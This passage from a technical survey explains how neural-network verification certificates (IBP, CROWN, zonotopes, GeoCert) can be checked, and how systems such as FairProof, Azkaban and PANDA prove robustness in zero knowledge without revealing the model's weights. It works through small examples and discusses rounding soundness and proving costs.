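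Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2025), in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, designed a certificate that several tools can produce and that records only the tree of splits. For each leaf, their checker builds a mixed-integer problem from the network's weights and uses Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, to confirm that it has no solution. The checker has about 800 lines of code, while α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT have about 20,000 each. The researchers tested it on 400 true properties of 16 networks with up to 1.7 million parameters. With NeuralSAT, 363 properties were verified and checked within 1,000 seconds, compared with 70 for Marabou and its own checker.

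These certificates are compact because they leave out the multipliers, but the sceptic then has to trust Gurobi. They would also be poorly suited to a zero-knowledge proof, which would have to cover the optimiser's search at every leaf unless the owner first expanded each leaf into multipliers and any further splits it needed.

Some tools save time by analysing a smaller network in place of the original, which means a sceptic must also trust the reduction. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, propose a certificate with two parts. One proves the property for the smaller network, and the other proves that the smaller network's possible outputs include all those of the original. A sceptic would then not need to trust the program that shrank the network. The tool uses IBP to shrink it, removing neurons with similar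 bounds and replacing their contribution to the next layer with an interval. Removing the second neuron from the example would leave y = ReLU(z₁) + [0, 2], which gives only y ≤ 4, so the tool would have to restore the neuron to prove either claim. The proposal is work in progress, and the researchers have not yet evaluated it.

TorchLean deals with the translation between programs. Developers usually train a network in one system and export it to a file for the verification tool, and a mistake in the conversion can leave the tool analysing a different function. George, Cruden and colleagues (2026), in *TorchLean*, define the network inside Lean, a proof assistant with a small trusted core, and use the same definition for running and verifying it. Their aim is theorems of the form

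checkCert(G, Φ, C) = true ⟹ Φ(⟦G⟧),

where G is the network's graph of operations, ⟦G⟧ the function it computes, Φ the property and C a certificate from any source, trusted or not.

On 30 problems about small image classifiers, IBP in Lean proved none and CROWN proved six. An external program running α-CROWN reported 13, but those count as TorchLean results only once Lean has replayed the bounds. For a much simpler linear classifier of handwritten digits, Lean confirmed robustness for 318 of 360 test images, averaging 0.032 milliseconds each. A sceptic still has to trust some of the arithmetic in the 30-problem runs, because they used ordinary floating-point numbers, which Lean's core cannot reason about.

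All these checkers still read the network's weights, so they do nothing for an owner who wants to keep the model secret.

### Checking certificates in zero knowledge

To hide the system as well, the owner proves in zero knowledge that the checker would accept the certificate. Researchers have done this for several kinds of software and hardware.

*Zero Knowledge Static Program Analysis* (Fang, Darais and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to abstract interpretation, the family of methods to which IBP belongs. Analysing a program this way produces a set of facts about what can happen at each point in the code, which serves the same purpose as the list of intervals for a network. The prover shows what the analysis concludes without revealing the source code. Proof size and verification time depend heavily on the cryptographic scheme. One scheme produced a 128-byte proof that took 1.4 milliseconds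 to verify, while another produced a 282-kilobyte proof that took 66 seconds.

Logic formulas can express deeper properties. A program is safe if no assignment of true and false values satisfies a formula describing an unsafe run. The certificate is a resolution proof, a chain of deductions that ends in a contradiction. For instance, "p or q" and "not p or q" together imply q, which contradicts a third clause, "not q". *Proving UNSAT in Zero Knowledge* (Luo, Antonopoulos and colleagues, 2022) represents each clause, such as "p or q", by a polynomial whose roots stand for its terms. One clause implies another if its polynomial divides the other's, and the prover can show this by supplying the quotient. The verifier then uses a random challenge to check the multiplication, much as it does for matrices. The verifier learns the number of steps in the proof and the size of its largest clause.

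Luo and colleagues also constructed formulas that took a standard solver more than 180 seconds to refute, but checking an existing refutation in zero knowledge took about five seconds. Their system verified properties of Linux and Windows device drivers in under five minutes each. It took up to three hours for programs with floating-point arithmetic, and ran out of memory on one proof with 600,000 steps.

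Memory is the main obstacle to larger proofs. Solvers normally write many deductions as one chain, but the original protocol splits each chain into single steps and commits to every intermediate clause. Checking whole chains would save memory but reveal their lengths. *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (Karthikeyan, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2026) hides the lengths by padding or cutting every chain to the same size. With chains of 16 steps, the new system certified about 62% more problems than the original. A refutation tree for a network can also leak information, because its shape depends on the secret weights. This problem doesn't arise with a list of IBP intervals, whose length depends only on the architecture.

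In these applications the formula is public, and only the proof that it is unsatisfiable is secret. Luo and colleagues left secret programs to future work, because the prover would also have to show that the secret formula describes the secret program correctly. *ZKSMT* (Luick, Kolesar and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to richer formulas, including secret ones. *ZSafe* (Liu, Parker and Luo, 2026) adds the missing step for hardware, with constraints that tie a hidden circuit design to the formula representing it. A network's owner must likewise show that the certificate concerns the committed weights. Safety proofs for hardware usually rely on an inductive invariant, a condition that holds at the start, survives every step and implies safety. Each of these three claims needs its own unsatisfiability check, so it helps that ZSafe handles related checks together. Liu and colleagues call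 ZSafe the first zero-knowledge framework to give formal safety guarantees for proprietary hardware. *Proving Circuit Functional Equivalence in Zero Knowledge* (Shen, Huang and Jin, 2026) had already addressed the related problem of proving that circuits compute the same function.

*Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026) uses Farkas' lemma itself. Model checking examines how a system behaves over time, for example whether a connection protocol can wait forever for a reply. The certificate is a ranking function, which assigns each state a non-negative whole number. This number never rises from one step to the next, and it falls at every step spent waiting. It cannot fall forever, so the waiting must end. Here the certificate is public and the system is secret, so the user has to choose a ranking function that does not reveal the system.

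The researchers built two versions. One lists every transition that would break the ranking rule and proves that the secret system contains none of them. The other describes the system with linear inequalities and uses Farkas multipliers as the secret witness. It restricts the multipliers to whole numbers from 0 to 2³², so the condition bᵀλ < 0 becomes bᵀλ ≤ −1. The prover then needs only matrix multiplications, equality proofs and range proofs.

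The check has to be small because proving it in zero knowledge can take longer than finding the multipliers, even though checking is less work than searching when both run as ordinary software. For one model of DHCP, the protocol that assigns addresses on a network, finding the multipliers for 1,649 claims took 25 seconds. Proving in zero knowledge that they were valid took 15 minutes, and verifying the proof took another two.

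| System | Certificate | What stays hidden | Size reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Facts about each point in a program | Source code | 2,000 lines in 29 minutes; 12,800 lines in 7 minutes with another scheme and a different analysis |
| Luo and colleagues | Resolution proof | The proof, but not the formula | 481,000 steps in 32 minutes |
| Berrang and colleagues | Public ranking function, with secret Farkas multipliers in one version | Initial states and transitions | About 2¹² states by listing, 2²¹ with multipliers, within 2 hours |
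| Liu and colleagues | Unsatisfiability proofs | Hardware design | Up to 300,000 gates; 90% of 69 problems within an hour |

### What neural networks add

Neural networks require far more arithmetic than these systems. A resolution proof consists of steps on symbols, and the systems that Berrang and colleagues studied have whole-number coefficients. A network's certificate involves every weight that affects the bound, which can mean many millions of real numbers.

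Quantisation also disturbs the multipliers, because Aᵀλ = 0 rarely holds exactly after rounding. Suppose rounding turns the multiplier 2 in the Farkas example into 1.99. The sum is then −0.01x₁ ≤ −0.51 instead of 0 ≤ −0.5. This still rules out a counterexample, since x₁ ≤ 1 makes the left side at least −0.01. In general, if every variable lies between −1 and 1 and r = Aᵀλ is the error left by rounding, the certificate remains valid as long as

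bᵀλ + Σ|rⱼ| < 0.

The prover can establish this with more range proofs, but the property must hold by a margin large enough to absorb the errors. In a large network, the errors come from very many terms.

Activation functions other than ReLU cause a different problem. ReLU consists of two straight pieces, so a finite tree can cover every case exactly. It is also convex, so a line that lies above it at both ends of an interval lies above it everywhere in between. The sigmoid function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) has neither advantage. Between −2 and 2, the line joining the ends of its curve has height 0.69 at z = 1, where the curve has height 0.73, so a checker that tested only the ends would accept a false upper bound. To certify a valid line, the checker needs an argument about every point in the interval, and the exponential in that argument has no direct counterpart in a finite field. A lookup table isn't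 enough, because it supplies only the curve's rounded values at individual points.

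## Proving interval bounds about hidden weights

The list of intervals that IBP produces is the simplest certificate to check in zero knowledge. It contains a lower and an upper bound for each neuron, and each layer's bounds are computed from the previous layer's using multiplication, addition and ReLU. There does not seem to be a published system that proves a plain IBP run, so the construction below is an illustration. It uses only tools that Zhong and colleagues use in their proofs for CROWN.

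### The construction

IBP depends on the sign of every weight. A positive weight adds most to a neuron when its input is as large as possible, and a negative weight when its input is as small as possible. Write W = W⁺ − W⁻, where W⁺ keeps the positive entries of W, W⁻ holds the absolute values of the negative entries, and both are zero elsewhere. If the values entering a layer lie between L and U, the values after the linear step lie between

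L′ = W⁺L − W⁻U + b and U′ = W⁺U − W⁻L + b.

These are the same intervals that the formula with centres and radii gives. The proof then goes as follows:

1. The owner turns the weights and biases into whole numbers and publishes commitments to W, b, W⁺ and W⁻ for every layer.
2. The owner proves that W = W⁺ − W⁻, that no entry of W⁺ or W⁻ is negative, and that multiplying W⁺ and W⁻ entry by entry gives zero.
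3. For a public region around x₀, both parties compute the first interval, from x₀ − ε to x₀ + ε. The owner commits to the intervals of all later layers.
4. For each layer, the owner proves the two equations for L′ and U′, and then proves that each result has been scaled back correctly.
5. For each hidden neuron, the owner proves by lookup that the next layer's L and U are ReLU(L′) and ReLU(U′).
6. In the last layer the owner uses CWₘ in place of Wₘ and Cbₘ in place of bₘ, and finishes with a range proof that u − U′ has no negative entry.

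Each committed interval appears in two equations, as the output of one layer and the input of the next, so the owner cannot change it between layers. The verifier never sees the intervals and learns only that the final bound is no larger than u.

Without the rule against negative entries in step 2, an owner could write the weight 1 as 0 − (−1). For an input between −1 and 1, the formula would then give an upper bound of −1, although the output can reach 1. Range proofs prevent this because in a finite field −1 is represented by a huge number, outside any reasonable range.

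The analysis is sound even without the condition that the entrywise product of P and N is zero. If P and N have no negative entries and P − N = W, then Wh = Ph − Nh ≤ PU − NL for every h between L and U. Suppose h lies between −1 and 1 and the owner writes the weight 1 as 3 − 2. The formula then gives an upper bound of 3 + 2 = 5, which is true but too loose to be useful. Splitting the weights badly only makes the owner's claim harder to prove, so a system could drop the condition to save work.

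The range proofs also prevent sums from wrapping around in the finite field. If the scaled weights are below 2¹⁶, the bounds are below 2³² and a layer has 1,000 inputs, then every sum stays below about 2⁶⁰, which is far too small to wrap around in a field of about 2²⁵⁴ elements.

The positive part of a number is its ReLU, so the prover can also use the lookup table for step 5 to prove the split in step 2. Zhong and colleagues use a ReLU table this way to split CROWN's matrices.

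### The two-neuron example

In the network with z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, the first weight matrix has the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). The owner splits it into W⁺, with rows (1, 1) and (1, 0), and W⁻, with rows (0, 0) and (0, 1). Both inputs run from −1 to 1, so

U′ = (2, 1) − (0, −1) = (2, 2),  L′ = (−2, −1) − (0, 1) = (−2, −2).

The ReLU lookups turn these into U = (2, 2) and L = (0, 0). The last layer has weights (1, 1), so y ≤ 4.

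If the public claim is y ≤ 4.5, the owner completes the proof by showing that 4.5 − 4 is not negative. With a scale of 10, the difference is 45 − 40 = 5, which is in a table of the integers from 0 to 50. For the claim y ≤ 3.5, the difference is 35 − 40 = −5, which is 96 modulo 101. (A real system would use a far larger prime.) Since 96 is not in the table, the owner has no valid witness for this claim, even though it is true.

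Cutting the region into four strips helps here as it does in ordinary IBP. The strips are public, so the verifier can check without any cryptography that they cover the region. The owner proves four runs, each giving the bound 2.5, which together prove y ≤ 2.5 over the whole region. All four runs use the same commitments and the same split of the weights.

### What the proof costs

The signs of the weights do not depend on the region, so the owner can prove step 2 once per model and reuse that proof for every later claim. The last layer is a partial exception because CWₘ depends on the claim. Local robustness uses one matrix C for each predicted class, so the owner of a ten-class network can prepare ten splits in advance.

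CROWN has no such shortcut, because it splits the matrix A at every backward step and A depends on the region. The following counts are for a network with ten layers of 1,000 neurons and 1,000 inputs. A "sign check" is one lookup that separates the positive part of a number, for either a ReLU or a matrix entry.

| Calculation | Multiplications in ordinary software | Numbers to scale back | Sign checks |
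|---|---|---|---|
| One prediction | 10 million | 10,000 | 9,000 |
| IBP on one region | 20 million | 20,000 | 18,000, plus 10 million once per model |
| CROWN on one region | 90 billion | at least 90 million | about 110 million |

After the one-off work on the weights, a proof about a whole region should take roughly twice as much computation as a proof about a single output.

The last two columns matter more than the first. Checking a matrix product with a random challenge takes work proportional to the number of entries in the matrices, so the owner doesn't have to prove 90 billion multiplications one by one. The owner still has to perform them, which takes a graphics processor a fraction of a second. Scaling and sign checks, however, need a lookup or a range proof for every number. In Zhong and colleagues' tests on a three-layer ReLU network with 1,024 neurons per hidden layer, lookups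 took 66 of the 107 seconds of proving time, and matrix multiplication took less than nine.

IBP's advantage would be smaller on small networks. The same system still took 45 seconds on a network with only 20 neurons per hidden layer, and nearly all of that time went to lookups. Much of it is fixed overhead that an IBP proof with the same tables would also have.

On a large network with few inputs, an owner could use IBP instead of CROWN and put the saved computation into splitting the region into smaller pieces. By the counts in the table, about 5,000 IBP runs need as many lookups and range proofs as one CROWN run. The runs can share their matrix checks if the owner places their intervals side by side as the columns of one matrix. For an image classifier with hundreds of inputs, 5,000 pieces are far too few to make much difference, and CROWN's tighter bounds help more.

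*Probabilistic Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Neural Network Robustness* (Han, 2025) avoids bounds altogether. It combines proofs of ordinary forward passes with verifiable randomness, which stops the owner from picking only inputs on which the network does well. But the result is only statistical evidence about the region and cannot rule out failures in a small part of it. Since an IBP proof takes about as much computation as two forward passes, sampling is attractive mainly for networks on which IBP's bounds are too loose to prove anything.

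### Rounding in the safe direction

Rounding is the main threat to analysis soundness in a proof of this kind. Suppose a network's output reaches 1.2349 somewhere in the region and IBP finds exactly that bound. If the proof system keeps only two decimal places, the public claim becomes y ≤ 1.23, which is false.

If the system rounds the bound down to 1.23, the final range proof succeeds and the verifier accepts a false claim. Rounding up to 1.24 prevents this, because the owner cannot prove that 1.23 − 1.24 is not negative. Rounding up can never certify a false claim, but it can block a true one, such as y ≤ 1.235.

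Outward rounding applies this rule everywhere, rounding upper bounds up and lower bounds down so that rounding can only widen an interval. This adds no work to the proof. To round q down to q′, the owner proves q = S · q′ + r, with a range proof for the remainder r. To round up, the owner proves S · q′ = q + r instead. For the earlier example of 378,081 and S = 1,000, this gives 379 with r = 919. Zhong and colleagues round every number down, which is unsafe for an upper bound.

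Small rounding errors can add up to a large one within a single layer. If 1,000 hidden neurons each have an upper bound of 0.0009 and the system keeps three decimal places, rounding down turns every bound into zero. If the next layer adds the neurons, the computed bound is 0 instead of 0.9. A dishonest owner could build a network like this on purpose. Outward rounding turns each bound into 0.001 and gives a total of 1, which is slightly loose but correct.

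Errors also grow with depth, because each layer multiplies the errors it receives by |W| and adds its own. If every row of |W| sums to g, outward rounding widens each end of the output interval by at most

(1 + g + g² + … + gᵐ⁻¹) / S

after m layers. With g = 2, S = 1,000 and ten layers, that is about 1.02, which would ruin most proofs. With S = 1,000,000 it is about 0.001.

IBP multiplies the original radius ε by the same factors, however. If no ReLU cuts anything off, the output radius is gᵐε, and rounding increases it by a share of at most

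1 / ((g − 1) S ε).

For g = 10, S = 1,000 and ε = 2/255, the increase is about 1.4% at any depth. If IBP's bounds are tight enough to prove a claim about a network, they will therefore usually still prove it after outward rounding, provided that 1/S is small compared with ε and the claim holds with a little margin.

CROWN is harder to round safely than IBP. IBP rounds only upper and lower bounds, so it is safe to round the upper bounds up and the lower bounds down. CROWN also rounds the coefficients in its linear functions. If a coefficient a multiplies an input x between −1 and 1, rounding a up raises ax when x is positive and lowers it when x is negative, so neither direction is always safe. The owner would have to add an allowance to the constant term, equal to the sum of each coefficient's rounding error times the largest possible size of its input, and prove that the allowance is large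 enough.

### Which network the proof is about

Rounding down can be correct when the deployed network itself works in scaled whole numbers and rounds down after every layer. If the exact sum is 1.2349, this network outputs 1.23, so the claim y ≤ 1.23 is true of it.

IBP can follow such a network exactly. Rounding down and ReLU never give a smaller result for a larger input, so applying either to both ends of an interval gives an interval that contains every possible result. If the proof rounds at the same points and to the same scale as the network, it has analysis soundness for that network without any outward rounding. This argument does not apply to CROWN, which gets its tighter bounds by letting terms cancel, because terms that the network has rounded separately may not cancel exactly.

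An owner can therefore ensure that the proof covers the deployed model by serving the whole-number network itself. Existing proofs of inference work on such networks, though quantisation may reduce their accuracy.

Most deployed networks use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and let the decimal point move. To extend a result from the whole-number network to a floating-point one, the owner needs a bound D on how much any output can differ between the two networks anywhere in the region. The gap between two classes' scores can then differ by at most 2D. If the owner proves that the predicted class scores at least 2D higher than every other class in the whole-number network, no other class can score higher than it in the floating-point network. D depends on the secret weights, so the owner must prove this bound in zero knowledge as well.

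Verification tools can help find D. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) applies zonotopes to quantised networks and adds linear constraints that exclude impossible ReLU outputs, which tightens the result without losing soundness.

The order of floating-point additions also affects the result. In double precision, adding 1 to 2⁵³ gives 2⁵³ again, so adding 1 twice has no effect, whereas adding 1 + 1 first gives 2⁵³ + 2. The usual remedy for zonotopes is to widen them by error terms based on the precision of the deployed program. Szász and colleagues concluded that this is still not sound in practice, and that guaranteeing soundness would probably take a prohibitive amount of computation. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, points to a similar gap outside bound propagation, in certification methods that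 measure how sensitive the output is to changes in the input.

A cruder allowance covers every order of addition. By a standard result in numerical analysis, a sum of n products in single precision differs from the exact sum by at most about n · 2⁻²⁴ times the sum of the products' absolute values, as long as no number becomes too large or too small for the format. For 1,000 inputs the factor is about 0.00006. An IBP proof could widen every interval by this amount and add a similar allowance for differences between the committed weights and the deployed ones. The widening would take about one more matrix-vector product per layer. Some networks contain very large weights that nearly cancel, and for those the allowance would be so large that the proof would fail, instead of certifying a bound that rounding errors could violate.

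### Proving floating-point arithmetic directly

The alternative is to prove the floating-point calculation itself. *Zero-Knowledge AI Inference with High Precision* describes ZIP, a system that does this for individual predictions in double precision.

Proving floating-point operations takes a lot of computation because the proof has to handle the digits, exponent and rounding of every number. One double-precision addition takes 15,637 logic gates and one multiplication takes 44,899. In whole-number arithmetic, each is a single operation in the finite field. At those rates, an IBP run on the ten-layer network above would need about 1.2 trillion gates. The shortcut for matrix products doesn't work either, because comparing Ar with B(Cr) relies on exact algebra, which rounding breaks.

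ZIP's main contribution concerns smooth activation functions such as GeLU, which many language models use instead of ReLU. Writing out GeLU gate by gate would take an estimated 6.8 million constraints, the equations that the proof has to check. ZIP needs about 5,800. The owner calculates the activation y in ordinary floating-point arithmetic and uses that value in the rest of the network. The proof shows only that y is close to f, the value of a polynomial approximation:

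|y − f| ≤ δ|f|.

A public table holds the coefficients of several polynomials, each for a different range of inputs. An ordinary lookup would let a dishonest owner combine coefficients from different polynomials, so ZIP adds constraints that force all the coefficients to come from the same polynomial. ZIP also hides which polynomial the owner used, because revealing it would show roughly how large the input was.

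An honest owner loses no precision this way, but a dishonest one could shift each activation by up to a fraction δ of the approximate value and still produce a valid proof. The researchers set δ to 0.09, or 9%, for GeLU and to 0.0009 for ELU, another smooth function. A region proof built on this technique would have to widen every interval by δ to remain sound. At 9% per layer, four layers could inflate the bounds by about 41%, even before the weights amplify the errors. ReLU avoids this problem because it needs no approximation.

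The researchers make a good case that precision can matter. A small language model with 11 million parameters classified film reviews with 85.7% accuracy in double precision and 77.1% in their fixed-point version. A fixed-point version with more digits would presumably lose less. But proving one prediction of this model took 37 hours, including more than 34 for the linear layers, and verifying it took 51 minutes. One GeLU took 240 milliseconds to prove, compared with less than one millisecond in two fixed-point systems. The researchers call their software an unoptimised proof of concept and expect parallel computing and special hardware to speed it up by several orders of magnitude. For now, whole numbers with a proved allowance for rounding look like the more practical basis for region proofs.

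### Azkaban

Azkaban, which Das, Ng and colleagues published in 2026, takes this approach with zonotopes instead of intervals. According to Zhong and colleagues, it proves in zero knowledge that DeepZono, a 2018 zonotope analysis, was run correctly, and it uses interval analysis of the fixed-point arithmetic to guarantee that quantisation preserves soundness.

A zonotope proof has to handle two kinds of rounding that IBP avoids. One comes from the slope of the band around an unstable ReLU, U/(U − L), which is rarely a round number. The owner does not have to prove this division, because any slope λ from 0 to 1 is safe if the band's height is at least −λL and at least (1 − λ)U. Two range proofs establish these inequalities. For an interval from −2 to 1, the ideal slope is ⅓. If the owner rounds it to 0.333, the two minimum heights are 0.666 and 0.667, so a band of height 0.667 contains the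 whole curve.

The other kind of error comes from rounding the coefficients of the noise variables, where, as with CROWN, neither direction is always safe. Every noise variable lies between −1 and 1, so the total error is at most the sum of the sizes of the coefficient errors, and the owner can cover it with one more noise variable. In the ten-layer network, a neuron in the last layer can have up to 10,000 coefficients. With S = 1,000,000, each coefficient contributes an error of at most a millionth, so the extra term for that layer is at most 0.01.

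Most of the proving work comes from the number of coefficients. If every hidden neuron is unstable, the ten layers have about 55 million coefficients, compared with 20,000 interval endpoints for IBP. An owner who wants to hide how many neurons are unstable has to reserve space for all 55 million, even if fewer are needed.

Zhong and colleagues report that their CROWN-based system proves claims faster than Azkaban and produces much smaller proofs, but this comparison leaves out Azkaban's stronger guarantee about rounding. Azkaban's proofs come with an argument that rounding has not made an accepted result false. The CROWN-based system relies instead on tests in which the quantised bounds stayed close to the ordinary ones, usually within a few per cent. Zhong and colleagues suggest that Azkaban's interval analysis could be adapted to supply the missing guarantee.

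## FairProof and PANDA, two systems that prove local robustness

Azkaban and the IBP construction both prove bounds on every neuron. FairProof, which Yadav and colleagues presented in 2024, instead uses the exact function the network computes. It also gives the customer a numerical measure of robustness, not just a yes or no. A loan applicant sends a bank the application x₀ and receives a prediction and a radius ε. The proof shows that every application within ε of x₀ would get the same prediction.

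PANDA, the CROWN-based system of Zhong and colleagues, came two years later. It handles networks with more than 10,000 times as many parameters.

### FairProof's search for the nearest decision boundary

A ReLU network divides its input space into polytopes, regions with flat sides, and is linear on each one. Each polytope has its own activation pattern, a list of which neurons are on (z ≥ 0) and off. The two-neuron network from the earlier sections has four polytopes, one for each case in the exact analysis. They meet along the lines x₁ + x₂ = 0 and x₁ − x₂ = 0, where one of the neurons switches. Each flat side is called a facet, and crossing one normally switches exactly one neuron.

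FairProof builds on an algorithm called GeoCert. Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis (2019), in *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples*, designed it to find the distance from x₀ to the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the prediction changes. The search works outwards from the polytope that contains x₀:

1. Compute the distance from x₀ to each facet of the current polytope, and put the facets in a queue sorted by distance.
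2. Take the nearest facet off the queue.
3. If this facet lies on the decision boundary, stop and report its distance.
4. Otherwise, cross to the polytope on the other side. If it is new, return to step 1, and if not, return to step 2.

Suppose the two-neuron network predicts "yes" when y ≥ 1 and "no" otherwise, its inputs can take any value, and x₀ = (0.8, 0.7). Both neurons are on, so y = 2x₁ = 1.6 and the prediction is "yes". The nearest facet is on the line x₁ = x₂, 0.07 away, where the second neuron switches off. The prediction does not change there, so the search crosses into the next polytope, where y = x₁ + x₂. The queue now contains two pieces of the decision boundary, one on the line x₁ = 0.5 and the other on x₁ + x₂ = 1. They meet at the corner (0.5, 0.5), which is the closest point to x₀ on both pieces, so the exact distance from x₀ to the decision boundary is √(0.3² + 0.2²) ≈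 0.36.

GeoCert also gives a valid radius if it is stopped early. Jordan and colleagues tested this on a digit classifier with three hidden layers of 20 neurons, for which neither GeoCert nor a mixed-integer optimiser could finish within five minutes per image. By then, GeoCert had proved a larger radius than the optimiser on every image tested, for example 2.25 against 2.0. The comparison somewhat favours GeoCert, because the optimiser tried only a few radii, such as 0.5, 1, 2 and 4.

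### A cheaper distance

Finding the exact distance to a facet means solving a small optimisation problem, and Yadav and colleagues judged that proving the solver's work in zero knowledge would take too much computation. They use the distance to the whole hyperplane aᵀx = b that contains the facet:

d = |b − aᵀx₀| / ‖a‖,

where ‖a‖ is the length of the vector a. The facet is only part of the hyperplane, so it can't be closer than d. In the example, the line x₁ = 0.5 is 0.3 away from x₀, so FairProof would report a radius of 0.3 instead of 0.36.

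Underestimating distances is safe. When the search stops, it has visited a connected set of polytopes that all have the same prediction. Any path from x₀ out of this set must cross a facet that is still in the queue, and every such facet is at least ε away. This argument does not depend on the order in which the search visited the polytopes, but FairProof still requires the owner to prove at every step that the chosen facet was the nearest one left. Proving only the final comparison would give the same guarantee with less work.

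The exact distance also has a short certificate that requires no solver. Every point of the facet on x₁ = 0.5 satisfies x₂ ≤ 0.5. Adding three times the equation to twice the inequality gives 3x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 2.5. At x₀, the left side is 3.8, so the facet is at least 1.3/√13 ≈ 0.36 away. An owner could commit to the multipliers 3 and 2, as with Farkas' lemma, and prove the larger radius.

### From fairness to robustness

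Yadav and colleagues wanted to prove local individual fairness, which requires a model to treat similar people alike. They measure similarity by straight-line distance, leaving out sensitive features such as gender. Two applicants who differ only in gender are therefore at distance zero and must get the same decision.

FairProof reduces fairness certification to local robustness. For each combination of sensitive feature values, the model owner holds those values fixed and runs GeoCert on the remaining features. The smallest radius across these runs is the fairness certificate. In the German credit data, the sensitive feature records whether the applicant is a foreign worker, so the owner runs GeoCert twice.

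The reduction also requires that the prediction for x₀ not change with the sensitive features, but the published algorithm does not appear to check this. For example, a model might reject every foreign worker and approve everyone else. With the feature fixed at either value, the model's prediction never changes, so neither search would find a decision boundary and nothing would limit the radius. The owner could then obtain a valid proof of fairness for an unfair model. One extra proof of inference for each combination of sensitive feature values would fix this.

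### The offline and online phases

Before deployment, the owner commits to the weights and computes a representative point inside every polytope and every facet. These points are used to prove that an activation pattern occurs, since running the network on a point inside a polytope produces that polytope's pattern. Some patterns are impossible. For example, with the neurons ReLU(x) and ReLU(x − 1), no input turns on the second neuron but not the first. The owner can also prove some facts about the polytopes in advance, which reduces the work for each customer.

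When a customer sends x₀, the owner proves that the starting polytope contains it and comes from the committed weights. For each step of the search, the owner then proves:

- the distances to the facets;
- that the next polytope shares the chosen facet and differs from the current one in a single neuron;
- whether the chosen facet lies on the decision boundary;
- that no facet left in the queue is nearer.

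Two final proofs cover the smallest radius and the prediction. The decision-boundary check takes the most time, since it requires comparisons at every step.

Yadav and colleagues measured the proving times on networks with two small hidden layers, averaging over 100 inputs. Besides the German data, they used the Credit data on loan defaults and the Adult data on incomes.

| Data | Hidden neurons | Facets taken off the queue | Offline proving | Online proving |
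|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 2 and 4 | 13 | 0.67 min | 1.17 min |
| German | 4 and 2 | 40 | 3.61 min | 4.90 min |
| Credit | 2 and 4 | 25 | 1.11 min | 2.08 min |
| Credit | 4 and 2 | 28 | 2.31 min | 3.52 min |
| Adult | 4 and 2 | 41 | 1.72 min | 3.94 min |
| Adult | 8 and 2 | 38 | 1.34 min | 3.94 min |

Yadav and colleagues highlight a result of 1.17 minutes and 43.5 KB per certificate on the German data, which comes from the fastest of their six networks. Another network for the same data, also with six hidden neurons, took four times as long because its searches covered three times as many facets. Online proving took five to eight seconds per facet on all six networks, and checking a proof took seconds.

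As expected, regularised models also received certificates with larger radii than overfitted ones. Regularisation keeps a network's weights small and discourages overfitting, which earlier research had linked to unfairness. However, it also tends to make a model smoother in every direction, so this result is stronger evidence about robustness than about how the models treat the sensitive feature.

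### Why FairProof's cost grows exponentially

Each additional neuron can cut every existing polytope in two. Jordan and colleagues give the classical formula for the largest number of regions that m hyperplanes can create in n dimensions:

1 + C(m, 1) + C(m, 2) + … + C(m, n),

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j of the m hyperplanes. Each neuron in the first layer contributes one hyperplane. If there are no more neurons than inputs, the sum is 2ᵐ. A layer of 20 neurons on a 784-pixel image can therefore create about a million polytopes. A layer of 1,024 neurons can create about 10³⁰⁸, and later layers cut these up further.

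The offline phase has to list all of them. The online phase visits only polytopes near x₀, but their number can also grow exponentially.

The method doesn't require listing every polytope in advance. Jordan and colleagues ran GeoCert as ordinary software, without such a list, on networks that distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s. It took an average of 4.8 seconds per image for a network with 70 hidden neurons and 21.9 seconds for one with 40. A model owner using FairProof could likewise compute representative points only for the polytopes that a search visits, but the online phase would still need a proof for every facet along the way.

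Yadav and colleagues suggest verifying only the final layers of large models, but leave this to future work. That would prove robustness to changes in the hidden neurons, but not to changes in the input unless the owner also bounds the earlier layers. Han, whose thesis builds on FairProof and GeoCert, instead used the random sampling described earlier.

### PANDA: committing to a CROWN run

PANDA avoids polytopes, and its proving time grows only polynomially with the number of neurons. The owner first runs a quantised version of CROWN as ordinary software and keeps a transcript of the lines that bound each activation, the bounds L and U on each neuron, and the coefficients A and d after every backward step. The owner commits to the transcript and the weights, then proves that each entry follows from the others.

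For the two-neuron network and the claim y ≤ 3.5, the last backward pass of the transcript is short:

| Stage | A | d |
|---|---|---|
| Start at the output | (1, 1) | 0 |
| After replacing each ReLU by its upper line | (½, ½) | 2 |
| After substituting z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂ | (1, 0) | 2 |

The largest value of x₁ + 2 over the region is 3, and a range proof shows that 3.5 − 3 is not negative.

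The matrix steps use the random-challenge method, and lookups prove that each matrix was split correctly into positive and negative parts. The verifier uses the public architecture to determine which proofs are required, and rejects a submission if any are missing, duplicated or out of place, so an owner can't leave out a step.

The prover chooses the lines for the activations outside the cryptographic proof. For smooth curves, CROWN finds these lines with an iterative search, but the proof only has to show that they are valid. In one test on a tanh network, computing the points where the lines touch the curve took less than a millisecond of the 197-second total proving time.

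### Checking the lines for ReLU

On the interval from −2 to 2, CROWN's upper line for ReLU is z/2 + 1. The owner proves that the line and ReLU are equal at both ends, 0 at z = −2 and 2 at z = 2. Because ReLU is convex, this is enough to show that the line is never below it on the interval.

The lower line is az, and the owner proves that a(a − 1) = 0, which restricts the slope a to the valid values 0 and 1. For α-CROWN, a range proof can instead show that a lies between 0 and 1.

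The same checks work for stable neurons. If L and U are both positive, the line through the two endpoints is z itself, and if both are negative, the line is zero. The proof therefore does not reveal which neurons are unstable.

Requiring exact equality at the ends is awkward after quantisation. An inequality at each end would be just as sound, as with the bands of a zonotope, and would let the owner round the line upwards.

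### Checking the lines for sigmoid and tanh

According to Zhong and colleagues, PANDA is the first privacy-preserving system to certify local robustness for networks with sigmoid or tanh activations. Both functions have S-shaped curves, which always rise, bending upwards to the left of zero and downwards to the right. Write σ for the curve and az + b for a proposed upper line, where a is positive and no steeper than the curve at zero. The owner must show that the gap

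g(z) = az + b − σ(z)

is never negative between L and U.

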